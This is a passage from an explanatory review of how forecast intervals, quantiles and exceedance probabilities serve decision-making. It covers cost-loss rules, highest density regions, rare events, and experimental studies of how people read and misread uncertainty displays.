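Each interval's upper end is the best booking for only one cost ratio. For an 80% equal-tailed interval, that ratio is always 9 to 1. For an HDI, it depends on the shape of the forecast. It is 4 to 1 here, but in the earlier epidemic example it is about 7 to 1 one week ahead and 4 to 1 sixteen weeks ahead. A planner who always used the HDI's upper end would act as if a shortage became less serious at longer horizons.

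### When users do not know their costs

Many people cannot put a figure on their losses. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) suggests that they may still be able to say roughly how many times worse a shortage is than a surplus, and this ratio is enough to find the critical quantile.

One of its case studies is a university statistics department that had to decide how many graduate students to offer funding. The department would lose teaching positions if it made too few offers and would have to find money elsewhere if it made too many. The forecast gave the 10%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 90% quantiles of the number of lost positions for each of five options, from 12 to 30 offers. A negative number meant students without funding.

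The 80% interval included zero for every option, so it could not show the chair which risk was greater, but the other quantiles did. With 20 offers, the department was as likely to lose positions as to have to fund extra students, while with 23, the chance of losing positions was one in three. The chair chose 23, and the department was able to fund everyone who accepted. That choice makes sense if losing a position is twice as bad as having to fund an extra student, although nobody had stated this ratio beforehand.

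### Costs that grow with the outcome

The cost-loss rule assumes the same loss however far the outcome passes the threshold. If the delivery company instead lost 10 for each day after the twentieth, it would also need to know how far delays beyond 20 days run past that point. In the exponential forecast, they do so by an average of 10 days, so the expected loss is still 13.5. If the average were only 2 days, with the same 13.5% probability of exceeding 20 days, the expected loss would be 2.7, and paying 12 for protection would be a mistake.

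*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) compares a bet with fixed stakes, where the decision depends on a single quantile, with an investment that has an uncertain return. Without taxes, an investor should pay at most the mean return. If the investor pays 50% tax on profits but cannot deduct losses, the highest acceptable price is the one at which the expected profit after tax equals the expected loss, which statisticians call an expectile. For an exponential return with a mean of $10 million, the tax lowers the limit from $10 million to $7.7 million. The investor could not work out either figure from an interval alone.

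### Rare, severe outcomes

An interval can leave out the very outcome that matters most. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, which introduces a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, compare two forecasts with the same mean. An adapted version is:

- Forecast A gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120.
- Forecast B gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two.

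Both have a mean of 1.2 deaths. (The paper prints one death instead of two in the second forecast, which would give a mean of 0.6.)

The 90% and 95% intervals for A contain only zero, whether they are equal-tailed or HDIs. The 90% interval for B is 0 to 2, so someone comparing the two might think A describes the safer place. At 99%, A's equal-tailed interval is 0 to 120, but its HDI still contains only zero.

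Suppose an aid agency can spend $50,000 on preparations that would save $10 million if more than 100 people died. C/L is 0.5%, so the agency should prepare under A, where the probability of more than 100 deaths is 1%, but not under B, where it is zero. Neither the mean nor the 90% interval would lead it to this choice.

Such forecasts are common in conflict research. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of monthly country observations were zero. Point predictions therefore tend to stay near zero where large-scale violence has not yet begun, which is where early warnings are most useful.

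Forecasts of rare events matter most to users who should act on small probabilities. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that the potential economic value of a forecast is always highest for users whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) equals the event's long-run frequency. For an event that occurs 1% of the time, these users need to know whether today's probability is above or below 1%.

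But small probabilities are hard to estimate. The German weather ensemble that Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used has 20 members, each a simulation of the coming weather. If a user estimates a probability by counting the members that pass the threshold, the smallest possible estimate above zero is 5%. If the simulations are independent, there is an 82% chance that an event with a true probability of 1% will appear in none of them. Hegre and colleagues asked for 1,000 simulated values per forecast, but found that even 1,000 gave poor estimates of quantiles beyond the 90% interval when the counts varied widely.

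Checking small probabilities is just as hard. In 1,000 independent forecasts of 1%, the event should occur about 10 times, with a standard error of 3. An agency with a C/L of 0.1% can safely act on a forecast of 1%, but one with a C/L of 0.8% can hardly tell whether the forecast is accurate enough.

### Decisions that suit a region or an interval

Some decisions call for the smallest set of outcomes with a given probability. In the customs example, suppose the company has to book an unloading crew in advance and pays the same for each day. To have an 80% chance that the crew is there when the shipment arrives, the company would pay least by booking the two parts of the highest density region, around days 5 and 25. These total 7.0 days, compared with about 22 for the equal-tailed interval.

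Search teams face a similar problem when choosing where to look. *MH370*, a notice from Australia's transport safety bureau about the missing Malaysia Airlines flight, outlines a main area of interest that holds about 90% of the probability. If every square kilometre takes the same effort to search and the team never overlooks the wreckage, the best area is a highest density region. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes a more general method, which divides the area into cells and allocates the available search effort to maximise the chance of detection. After an unsuccessful search, planners update the probabilities before choosing where to look next.

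An interval can also be enough for someone who wants a guarantee rather than the best average result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, considers a user who wants the best result achievable with, for example, 80% probability. The user can choose the action with the best worst-case result inside an 80% interval. The actual result will be at least that good whenever the outcome falls inside the interval.

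For the machine booking, suppose an unneeded day costs 1 and a day without a machine costs 4. The company gets the lowest worst-case cost by choosing a booking that costs the same at both ends of the interval:

- With the HDI, it books 12.9 days and has an 80% chance of a cost of at most 12.9.
- With the equal-tailed interval, it books 18.6 days and has an 80% chance of a cost of at most 17.6.

The guaranteed cost is 0.8 times the interval's width, so the HDI gives the best guarantee because it is the shortest.

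This advantage depends on the costs. Simeone shows that the best set for such a user is the one allowing the best worst-case result, which may not be the shortest. If only long delays were costly, the best 80% set would always run from zero to the 80% quantile. For a delay forecast with its peak in the middle, the HDI would end at a higher value and give a worse guarantee.

The coverage guarantee may also hold only on average. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a similar worst-case rule for sets with correct average coverage, which conformal prediction provides.

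A more serious limitation is that the guarantee does not account for how bad the outcomes it does not cover are. If the company books 12.9 days, its cost will average 53 in the 20% of cases where the delay exceeds 16.1 days. In the conflict example, an aid agency that wanted only a 90% guarantee would have no reason to prepare for 120 deaths.

Hullman and colleagues also object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so users have to decide for themselves how to choose between them. They could plan for the worst member, but that may not suit the decision. With a calibrated probability for each diagnosis, a doctor can weigh the chance of a rare but deadly disease against the cost of sending the patient to a specialist.

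### Matching the format to the decision

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* distinguishes five types of user. The first has little at stake, like someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt, and needs only a single temperature. The second wants a general idea of how accurate the forecast is likely to be, and the third wants to know whether a change, such as a rise in HIV prevalence, is larger than expected. An interval can serve both of these users. The fourth has to keep a risk low and needs a quantile, such as the 5% quantile used to limit bowhead whale hunting and protect the population. The fifth has explicit costs, like a wind energy company that pays a penalty if it fails to supply the power it promised.

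None of the paper's five case studies involved the fifth type. The paper concludes that formal decision theory may be less useful in practice than statisticians and economists often claim, because people may not know their losses and the calculations take effort. The cost-loss rule and the critical quantile avoid much of this difficulty because each needs only a ratio of two costs.

| Decision | What the user needs | Example |
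|---|---|---|
| Whether to prevent a fixed loss | Exceedance probability at the user's threshold | Renting a machine in case a delivery is over 20 days late |
| How much to order when unit costs are constant | Critical quantile | Baking 618 bagels |
| Which days or places to cover at equal cost | Highest density region | Booking an unloading crew |
| How to limit the cost in most cases | Interval or one-sided limit suited to the costs | Booking a machine for 12.9 days |
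| Whether a new figure is surprising | Equal-tailed interval | Checking a rise in HIV prevalence |
| How to act when costs grow unevenly with the outcome | Full distribution | Preparing for delays that become more costly each day |

A forecaster with many users seldom knows all their thresholds and costs. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, there is a 30% chance that early rains will be followed by a dry spell. A farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop may wait to plant, while one with a secure income elsewhere may plant now. They prove that a well-calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message based on it, because each farmer can apply a different threshold. In 2025, an Indian government programme used their system to send weekly probabilities of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers.

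An interval also leaves out information that some users need, but a full distribution may be too much for others. The forecaster can publish the full distribution for those who can use it and give everyone else an interval with a few exceedance probabilities. For the delivery, the forecast could read, "The 80% interval for the delay is 1.1 to 23.0 days, with a 10% chance of a longer delay. The chance of a delay of more than 20 days is 13.5%, and the chance of more than 30 days is 5%."

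## Experiments comparing intervals with single-value forecasts

The cost-loss rule and the critical quantile describe how to use a forecast well, but people who see an interval may not use it that way. Psychologists study this by giving several groups the same decision. One group sees a single-value forecast, such as a night-time low of 36°F, and another also sees how uncertain it is. The single-value group is essential because people already know that forecasts can be wrong. Without such a group, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) point out in their review of this research, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, researchers can't tell whether participants learned anything new from the uncertainty information.

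Participants in experiments on temperature forecasts and production planning received intervals, while those in experiments about icy roads mostly received the probability of freezing. The icy-road results therefore support reporting uncertainty but are weaker evidence about intervals in particular.

### Temperature intervals

Roulston and Kaplan (2009), in *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty*, asked students to choose between possible outcomes for upcoming temperatures and paid them a small cash reward if the outcome they chose occurred. Whatever subject they studied, students who saw 50% and 90% intervals as well as the expected temperature chose the most probable outcome more often than those who saw only the expected temperature.

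*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) describes three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Some participants saw only a single temperature for the day's high or the night's low, while others also saw an 80% interval. Those who saw intervals were more decisive and better at identifying unreliable forecasts.

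Savelli and Joslyn also asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. People who had seen an interval gave a narrower range than people who had seen a single value. Without an interval, participants expected more uncertainty than there was, rather than treating the forecast as exact.

The interval improved decisions about freeze warnings because it showed whether the freezing point was inside or outside the likely range. If 32°F is below the lower end of an 80% equal-tailed interval, the chance of freezing is less than 10%. Participants could use the interval without fully understanding it. According to Joslyn and Savelli, most people in an earlier study could not accurately explain such an interval in their own words.

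In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) tested whether the benefit of intervals extended beyond undergraduates. In two experiments, members of the wider public made decisions using either intervals or single values. Those with intervals were better at recognising when they needed to take precautions, regardless of their education.

### Misreading the interval

When Savelli and Joslyn showed participants the 80% interval as a chart, 36% mistook its upper end for the day's high and its lower end for the night's low. The chart showed the interval as a bracket. Participants misread it even though the single-value forecast was in the middle and a prominent key explained each number. Joslyn and Savelli call reading a display of uncertainty as a fixed quantity a deterministic construal error.

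The error can change a decision. Suppose the forecast for the night's low is 36°F, with an 80% interval of 30 to 42°F. Someone who mistakes 30°F for the forecast low will expect a freeze, but if forecast errors are normal, the chance of 32°F or below is only about 20%.

The researchers first assumed that their chart was badly designed, so they tried other versions:

- They drew the bracket with broken lines, or replaced it with a bar that had blurred ends.
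- They turned the bracket around so that people would read the single-value forecast first.
- They moved the key inside the forecast.
- They added a line between the day's high and the night's low, to show where the daily change in temperature really was.
- They gave only the single temperature, followed by a plus/minus sign and the size of the expected error.

People still made the mistake with every version, even the plus/minus version, where they had to add or subtract the error themselves to arrive at the wrong answer. When the researchers described the interval in words and numbers, 94% of participants correctly identified the forecast high and low.

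Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people prefer to think about one outcome because this takes less effort than considering several. Weather websites also often show the day's high and low together, so participants may have expected to see those. Average decision quality was the same with the bracket as with text, so the chart had no advantage to offset the misreadings. Grounds and colleagues found the same error in their experiments, and it disappeared when they left out the charts.

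Experts make similar errors. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters took deeper colours on a map of the probability of rain to mean heavier rain. Many people, including some emergency managers, read the cone of possible hurricane paths as the size of the storm. People can misread text too. In a German survey, most respondents thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

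Most experiments would not detect these misreadings, because researchers tell participants in advance that a display shows uncertainty or reveal it in their questions. Savelli and Joslyn noticed the problem only because they had asked participants for the most likely temperature. Joslyn and Savelli recommend starting with an open question about what the display means and showing each participant only one format.

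Grounds and colleagues also found that participants made an arithmetic error. When asked separately about outcomes inside and outside the interval, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. For example, someone might correctly assign 80% to an 80% interval but then assign 20% to each side, for a total of 120%. In the delivery example, this person would think the chance of a delay over 23.0 days was 20% instead of 10%. If a delay that long caused a $100,000 loss, they would pay $12,000 for protection against an expected loss of only $10,000. In the experiments, however, people who overestimated these probabilities did not consistently make worse decisions. Differences in numeracy and working memory explained only part of either error.

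### Probabilities of icy roads

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) introduced a task that many later researchers adapted. Participants manage a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the temperature falls to freezing. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only the forecast temperature. So did people who saw how likely the temperature was to be within one standard error of the forecast, an interval that contains about 68% of outcomes if errors are normally distributed.

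Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) used a similar task and also found that probabilities improved decisions overall. But participants did not benefit when the probability of freezing was low and salting was still the better choice.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes three road-ice experiments that correspond to those in Joslyn and LeClerc (2012). In the first, 304 students decided whether to salt roads on each of 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the penalty for not salting before a freeze was $6,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was above 16.7%. These amounts were imaginary, but students earned about $5 to $10 in cash for good decisions.

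All participants saw a forecast temperature. One group also saw the probability of freezing, such as 20%, and another saw it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. A third group saw advice from a computer that applied the 16.7% rule. The forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F for half of the nights and 6.5°F for the other half.

LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather did not affect the results. The table shows how much each group's decisions cost per night above the minimum, for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The two error rates come from accurate forecasts with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing, close to the point where salting becomes worthwhile.

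| Information added to the temperature | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | Salted when not worthwhile | Did not salt when worthwhile | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $521 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| Probability | $91 | $355 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

Showing participants the probability reduced the extra cost by about a third on average, from $330 to $223 a night. The difference is about three quarters of the standard deviation between participants, a large effect for this kind of experiment. The results were similar whether LeClerc expressed the uncertainty as a probability or a frequency.

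Yet every group did worse than it would have by salting every night. With the accurate forecasts, salting every night would have cost only $76 a night more than the minimum. With the inaccurate ones, it was the best strategy, because the probability of freezing was always at least 26%.

Participants salted too little because few of them worked out when salting was worthwhile. LeClerc analysed 226 students' descriptions of their strategies, and only two students mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who said they salted above a certain probability gave an average threshold of 31%, nearly twice the correct figure. This helps explain why the students who saw probabilities avoided unnecessary salting but left the roads unsalted on 65% of the nights when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%.

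Joslyn and Savelli report a similar weakness in two studies of tornado warnings. Maps of tornado probability led to more protective decisions than ordinary warnings did when the probability was above about 50% or 60%, but made little difference when it was lower.

The benefit in LeClerc's experiment also depended on the order of the forecasts. Among the 134 students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, adding the probability made no significant difference. When they later received the accurate forecasts, their extra cost was $165 a night with the probability and $179 with the temperature alone. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less than students who had started with those forecasts. A forecaster who adds probabilities after a long run of poor forecasts may therefore see little improvement at first.

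In the second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the computer's advice either mathematically or by describing its long-run benefit. Neither explanation significantly lowered the expected cost of students' decisions, although students with advice made somewhat fewer errors near the 16.7% threshold. In the third, with 178 students, those who saw both advice and the probability had an expected cost of $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc recommends providing both advice and the probability. But no group in that experiment saw the probability without advice, so the result does not show how much the advice contributed.

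### Production planning

Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, found no improvement from using intervals. Participants saw a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval for demand and decided how much of several products to make for the following week. For some decisions, each unit of shortage cost twice as much as each unit of surplus, and for others, each unit of surplus cost twice as much as each unit of shortage.

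Intervals did not improve participants' production decisions. Participants who saw them were less likely than those who saw only a point forecast to make extra units when shortages cost more than surpluses, and fewer units when surpluses cost more.

These costs left little room for improvement. For example, if demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 80, and each missing unit costs $2 and each surplus unit $1, the order that minimizes expected cost is the 67% quantile. That is 534 units, only 34 more than the mean.

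| Production | Expected cost | Extra cost compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 units (point forecast) | $96 | 10% |
| 534 units (critical quantile) | $87 | 0% |
| 554 units (upper end of 50% interval) | $90 | 3% |
| 657 units (upper end of 95% interval) | $159 | 82% |

A planner who ignored both the uncertainty and the unequal costs would pay only 10% more than necessary. Using the upper end of the 95% interval as a production target would cost much more. If a missing unit cost nine times as much as a surplus one, making 500 units would more than double the expected cost, so the interval could help a planner far more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do not automatically use intervals well, but weaker evidence that intervals are useless for planning production.

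Goodwin and colleagues proposed a simple rule of thumb for using intervals and calculated that applying it to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a later production experiment. Participants who were given scenarios for the product as well as its past demand made production decisions further from the optimum than those who saw only past demand. In both experiments, more information about uncertainty did not improve decisions, although scenarios differ from intervals in having no stated probability of containing the outcome.

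### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how closely the information matches the decision. A road manager needs the probability of freezing to compare it with the ratio of the two costs. An interval can work almost as well if one of its ends is at the right quantile. With LeClerc's costs, a manager could salt whenever the lower end of a 67% equal-tailed interval was at or below freezing. Roulston and colleagues gave their participants a range of one standard error, which is very close to a 67% interval.

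In the production task, the best choices were the 33% and 67% quantiles, which are the ends of a 33% interval. Participants who saw a 50% or 95% interval had to work out how far to move from its centre towards one end, which few people could judge without help. With normally distributed demand, the correct distance is 64% of the way for the 50% interval and 22% for the 95% interval.

Information about uncertainty can also help people choose quantities, not just make yes-or-no decisions. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018) in which people decided when to arrive at a bus stop. Like choosing a production quantity, this means weighing the consequences of erring in each direction, in this case arriving too early or too late. People who saw information about uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw a single arrival time. The most helpful charts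 showed the whole distribution, or the probability of the bus arriving by each time, so participants could find the quantile they needed.

Participants' familiarity with what is being forecast may also matter. Most people have seen many weather forecasts turn out slightly wrong, and in Savelli and Joslyn's experiments the interval corrected participants' expectation of too wide a range of outcomes. Participants in a production experiment have no such experience with invented products.

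Feedback is another possible explanation. LeClerc's students could learn from experience because they saw the actual temperature after each of 120 decisions. But the students who saw only the forecast temperature got the same feedback and still did worse, so feedback alone cannot explain the advantage of probabilities. Feedback can even do harm when the event is rare. Someone who salts at a 20% chance of freezing will find the salt unnecessary four times out of five, and may conclude that salting wastes money. To separate the effects of feedback and subject matter, researchers would need to give participants the same production task with and without feedback.

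Differences in numeracy are a less convincing explanation. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, studied numeracy, age and education in three road-ice experiments. More numerate participants made better decisions when they saw numerical uncertainty, but seeing it left no group substantially worse off. When Grounds removed the other predictors from the analysis, more numerate participants did better with every format, including those without probabilities. Numeracy therefore seems to help people find a good strategy as well as understand the forecast.

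### Trust and confidence

In LeClerc's first experiment, students who saw probabilities or frequencies trusted the forecasts more, unless they had started with the inaccurate forecasts. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggest that a forecast may seem more correct if the weather falls within a predicted range, even if the single-value forecast was wrong.

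This may not apply to every subject. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* explains that people expect precision in some fields, such as medicine, but not in others, such as political forecasting. When outcomes vary a lot, precise predictions may seem less trustworthy than vague ones. Responses also depend on how the question is worded. In an early study, one group found a narrow estimate more believable than a wide interval that contained it, but a second group, asked which they were more sceptical about, also chose the narrow one.

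People can trust a forecast more without feeling more confident in the decision they base on it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Every participant used three versions: one without intervals, one with 95% intervals shown as shaded bands, and one that also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

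After using each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.0 without intervals, 3.9 with them, and 4.4 with both intervals and the record of past forecasts. The 4.4 average was not significantly different from either of the others. Participants always used the version with the record last, so practice may have affected its rating.

Participants identified the days that needed a staffing change about equally well with and without intervals. Their average score was 0.96 without intervals and 0.94 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and performance across the three versions, but with 16 participants they could have missed one.

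Many participants also misread the bands. Asked which days had the least certain absence forecasts, participants scored only 0.31, even though they could open an explanation that a wider band meant more uncertainty. With the record of past forecasts, the score was 0.50. The lower confidence may therefore reflect confusion as well as a better understanding of the risk.

When a forecast really is uncertain, someone who was sure of a decision should become less confident. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of 17 lay people who used a model to predict house prices, in which information about the model's uncertainty led them to think more carefully and rely on the model less uncritically. To find out whether intervals have this effect on ward managers, researchers would need to measure how often the managers' schedules leave a ward understaffed or overstaffed.

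### Participants, stakes and types of interval

Many of these experiments used students and offered small rewards. A student who left a road untreated lost a few dollars at most, while a real road manager might face accidents. The students also made 120 decisions in one sitting, so they could treat a penalty as one of many small losses, which someone who has to decide once whether to evacuate a house cannot do.

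The hospital study is closer to professional work, but its participants answered questions about a schedule that nobody would use. Rollwagen and colleagues also drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so the study does not show how staff would respond to intervals from a model.

None of these experiments compared a highest density interval (HDI) with an equal-tailed one. The two would have been identical for the temperature forecasts in LeClerc's experiments, which followed normal distributions. The choice matters for lopsided forecasts, and researchers could test it using the earlier decision about renting a substitute machine. They could show half of the participants the HDI for the delivery delay and the other half the equal-tailed interval, label both "80%", and see whether fewer people in the HDI group decide to rent.

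## What readers infer from an interval's width, level and display

Any interval the manager saw in such a test would consist of two numbers and a label. To judge the chance of a delay longer than 20 days, the manager would have to guess how the probability is spread inside the interval and how quickly it falls off outside. Psychologists have studied these guesses by showing people an interval and asking for probabilities that it does not state.

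### The shape people assume

In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, Tak, Toet and Van Erp (2015) showed people a week of forecast temperatures as a line, with a band around it that widened from day to day. A red dot marked a temperature on one of the days, and participants estimated the probability that the actual temperature that day would be higher. They had no explanation of the band, but their answers roughly followed a normal distribution centred on the line. The same team found a similar result in an earlier experiment, in which 140 non-experts judged where the boundary between two layers of earth lay.

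In their summary of this work, *Visualizing uncertainty*, Toet, Tak and van Erp (2016) report that less numerate participants assumed a flatter distribution, in which values near the edge of the band were almost as likely as those in the middle. Participants in general overestimated the probability of higher temperatures, especially the less numerate. A denser fill made extreme values seem more likely. People also gave different probabilities to a dot halfway to the edge of a wide band and a dot halfway to the edge of a narrow one, so the distribution they assumed did not simply scale with the band's width.

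A normal distribution is a good guess for most temperature forecasts but a poor one for lopsided forecasts. Suppose a manager sees an 80% interval for the delivery delay and assumes a normal distribution centred on its midpoint, with 10% of the probability beyond each end. The table compares the manager's inferences with the actual forecast.

| | Actual forecast | Inferred from the HDI (0 to 16.1 days) | Inferred from the equal-tailed interval (1.1 to 23.0 days) |
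|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 6.9 days | 8.0 days | 12.0 days |
| Chance of more than 20 days | 13.5% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Chance of more than 30 days | 5.0% | 0.02% | 1.8% |

The HDI gives this manager a better idea of a typical delay but a dangerously wrong idea of long delays. With the equal-tailed interval, the manager would rent the substitute machine, the right decision at a 12% threshold. But the manager would also expect a typical delay to be nearly twice as long as it is. Both intervals make a delay of more than a month seem much less likely than it is.

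A manager who assumed a flat distribution would make similar mistakes. If they assumed that the same density continued just beyond each end of the interval, they would put the chance of a delay over 20 days at zero with the HDI and 21% with the equal-tailed interval.

An interval can mislead readers even more when the forecast has two peaks. In the customs example, the equal-tailed interval is 4.0 to 26.3 days. A reader who assumed a normal distribution would put about 47% of the probability between 8 and 19 days, but the forecast puts 0.14% there.

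These figures extend the experiments to asymmetric bands, which were not tested. In the temperature study, Tak and colleagues drew only bands that were symmetric around the central line. A median marked well off-centre might be enough to show readers that a forecast is lopsided.

### How the nominal level changes the inference

Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested whether people infer the same distribution from intervals with different levels. They gave 194 students the average annual rainfall of four invented towns, each with an interval for a single year's total. The intervals had levels of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, but all four implied nearly the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. For each town, the students quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average.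 The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86% for every town.

Given the 95% interval, a student of average numeracy put the chance of being within 6 inches at 58%, when the correct figure was 68%. Estimates from the 60% and 75% intervals were fairly accurate. Rinne and Mazzocco also checked whether a normal distribution, one with a sharper peak, or a completely flat one best fitted each student's answers.

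| Level and interval | Normal | Sharper peak | Flat | Average standard deviation of the normal fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, ±5 inches | 79 students | 83 | 32 | 5.9 inches |
| 75%, ±7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 | 6.2 |
| 90%, ±10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 | 6.6 |
| 95%, ±12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 | 7.8 |

Each fit used only three answers, so any one student's classification is unreliable, but the shift towards flat shapes at high levels is large.

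Proportional reasoning explains much of this. Someone who knows that 95% of years fall within 12 inches of the average may reason that half the distance holds half the probability, or 47.5%, which is 21 percentage points too low. On this question, the students whose answers fitted a flat distribution were 20 points too low on average. With the 75% interval, the same reasoning gives 64%, close to the correct 68%. The ends of a 95% interval lie far out in the tails, where extra width adds little probability, and few people have much experience of such rare outcomes.

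Because of this error, a farmer whose crop fails whenever rainfall is more than 6 inches from the average would put the risk of losing it at 42% instead of 32%, and might pay too much for insurance.

Rinne and Mazzocco suggest 75% as a better standard level. Their results are clearer evidence against 90% and 95% than for 75% over 60%, since the 60% interval led to slightly fewer flat distributions than the 75% interval. They did not test 80%.

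In Rinne and Mazzocco's study, more numerate students were somewhat more accurate overall but also more likely to infer a flat distribution. With the 95% interval, a flat distribution fitted the answers of 52% of the highest numeracy scorers and 35% of the lowest. Tak and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because their temperature charts gave participants nothing to calculate with, while Rinne and Mazzocco's students received numbers and a stated probability, which may have encouraged proportional arithmetic.

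### Whether a wide interval seems more or less certain

A wide interval is more likely to contain the outcome than a narrow one inside it. But it also shows that the forecaster cannot predict the outcome precisely, so readers could take the width as a sign of either certainty or uncertainty.

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, tested which reading is more common. In five experiments, 923 participants from Britain, Norway and the United States compared intervals that two teams of climate scientists gave for the same quantity, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and of 2.2 to 5.4°C. Participants chose which forecast conveyed more certainty (or uncertainty), or which was more likely (or more certain) to be correct.

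Across the four experiments that offered three possible answers, 45% of participants treated the narrow interval as more certain and 26% the wide one. The answers depended heavily on the question's wording. When asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most people chose the narrow interval. When asked which was more certain to be correct, about 40% chose the wide interval and 25% chose the narrow one, even though the wide interval contained every value in the narrow one.

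In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide interval can be linked with uncertainty about the outcome or with a better chance of being right, using forecasts of a 20 to 60 cm and a 30 to 50 cm rise in sea level. The students found the link with uncertainty more natural. The difference was modest, averaging 0.42 points on seven-point scales, and was unrelated to numeracy.

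None of these intervals came with a probability. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people considered a wide interval with 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. Much of the ambiguity may therefore come from leaving out the nominal level.

### Why forecasters have a reason to report narrow intervals

People may prefer a narrow interval even when they know it missed the true value. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a study in which respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Respondents were told that the correct number was 159, and 90% still preferred the narrower one.

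Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the interval's midpoint to the truth, divided by the interval's width. This is 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 0.06 for the wide one, so the wide estimate is far more accurate. But it is also 25 times as wide, and respondents gave more weight to how uninformative it was.

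That preference can be justified. If both estimates were 80% intervals, the narrow one would have the better interval score, at 100 (a width of 10 plus a penalty of 90) compared with 250 for the wide one. The wide estimate scores better only if the nominal level is above 92.5%. Since the estimates had no stated level, respondents could reasonably treat them as rough guesses rather than near-guarantees.

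This preference for narrow intervals can reward forecasters who overstate their confidence. Yaniv and Foster point out that an audience can see how informative a forecast is immediately, but can judge its accuracy only after the outcome. Suppose two forecasters have the same information and normally distributed errors. One reports a true 80% interval, and the other reports a 60% interval labeled "80%". The second interval is 34% narrower and looks better immediately. After ten independent forecasts, which take a decade if each covers a separate year, the second forecaster still has a 17% chance of at least eight hits, while the first has a 32% chance of fewer than eight.

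People seem to follow this incentive even without competition. Yaniv and Foster asked one group to give 95% intervals for the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions, and asked a second group to choose whatever precision felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked. The first group's intervals were not significantly wider than the second's, and they contained only 43% of the correct answers. But the correlation between a person's interval widths and the size of their errors averaged 0.76, so a user could still tell from the widths which answers tended to be more reliable, even though the stated 95% could not be trusted.

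People are most drawn to narrow intervals when they know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise to be and found that they often gave answers they were not confident in to be informative, particularly on unfamiliar questions. Respondents could avoid this when "don't know" was allowed as an answer. Mandelkern, a co-author of an essay on the same trade-off between confidence and informativeness, argues that narrow intervals may therefore reflect a reasonable attempt to be useful rather than overconfidence. However, the interval is still too narrow for someone who relies on the stated probability.

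Users do not always prefer narrow intervals. In *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats*, Önkal and Bolger (2004) had 102 business students choose stocks using four kinds of forecast and rate the usefulness of each kind from 1 to 7. The students gave 95% intervals an average rating of 5.5, 50% intervals 4.9 and point forecasts 4.7. Some students received intervals 50% wider than calculated and others 50% narrower, but this had no significant effect on the ratings.

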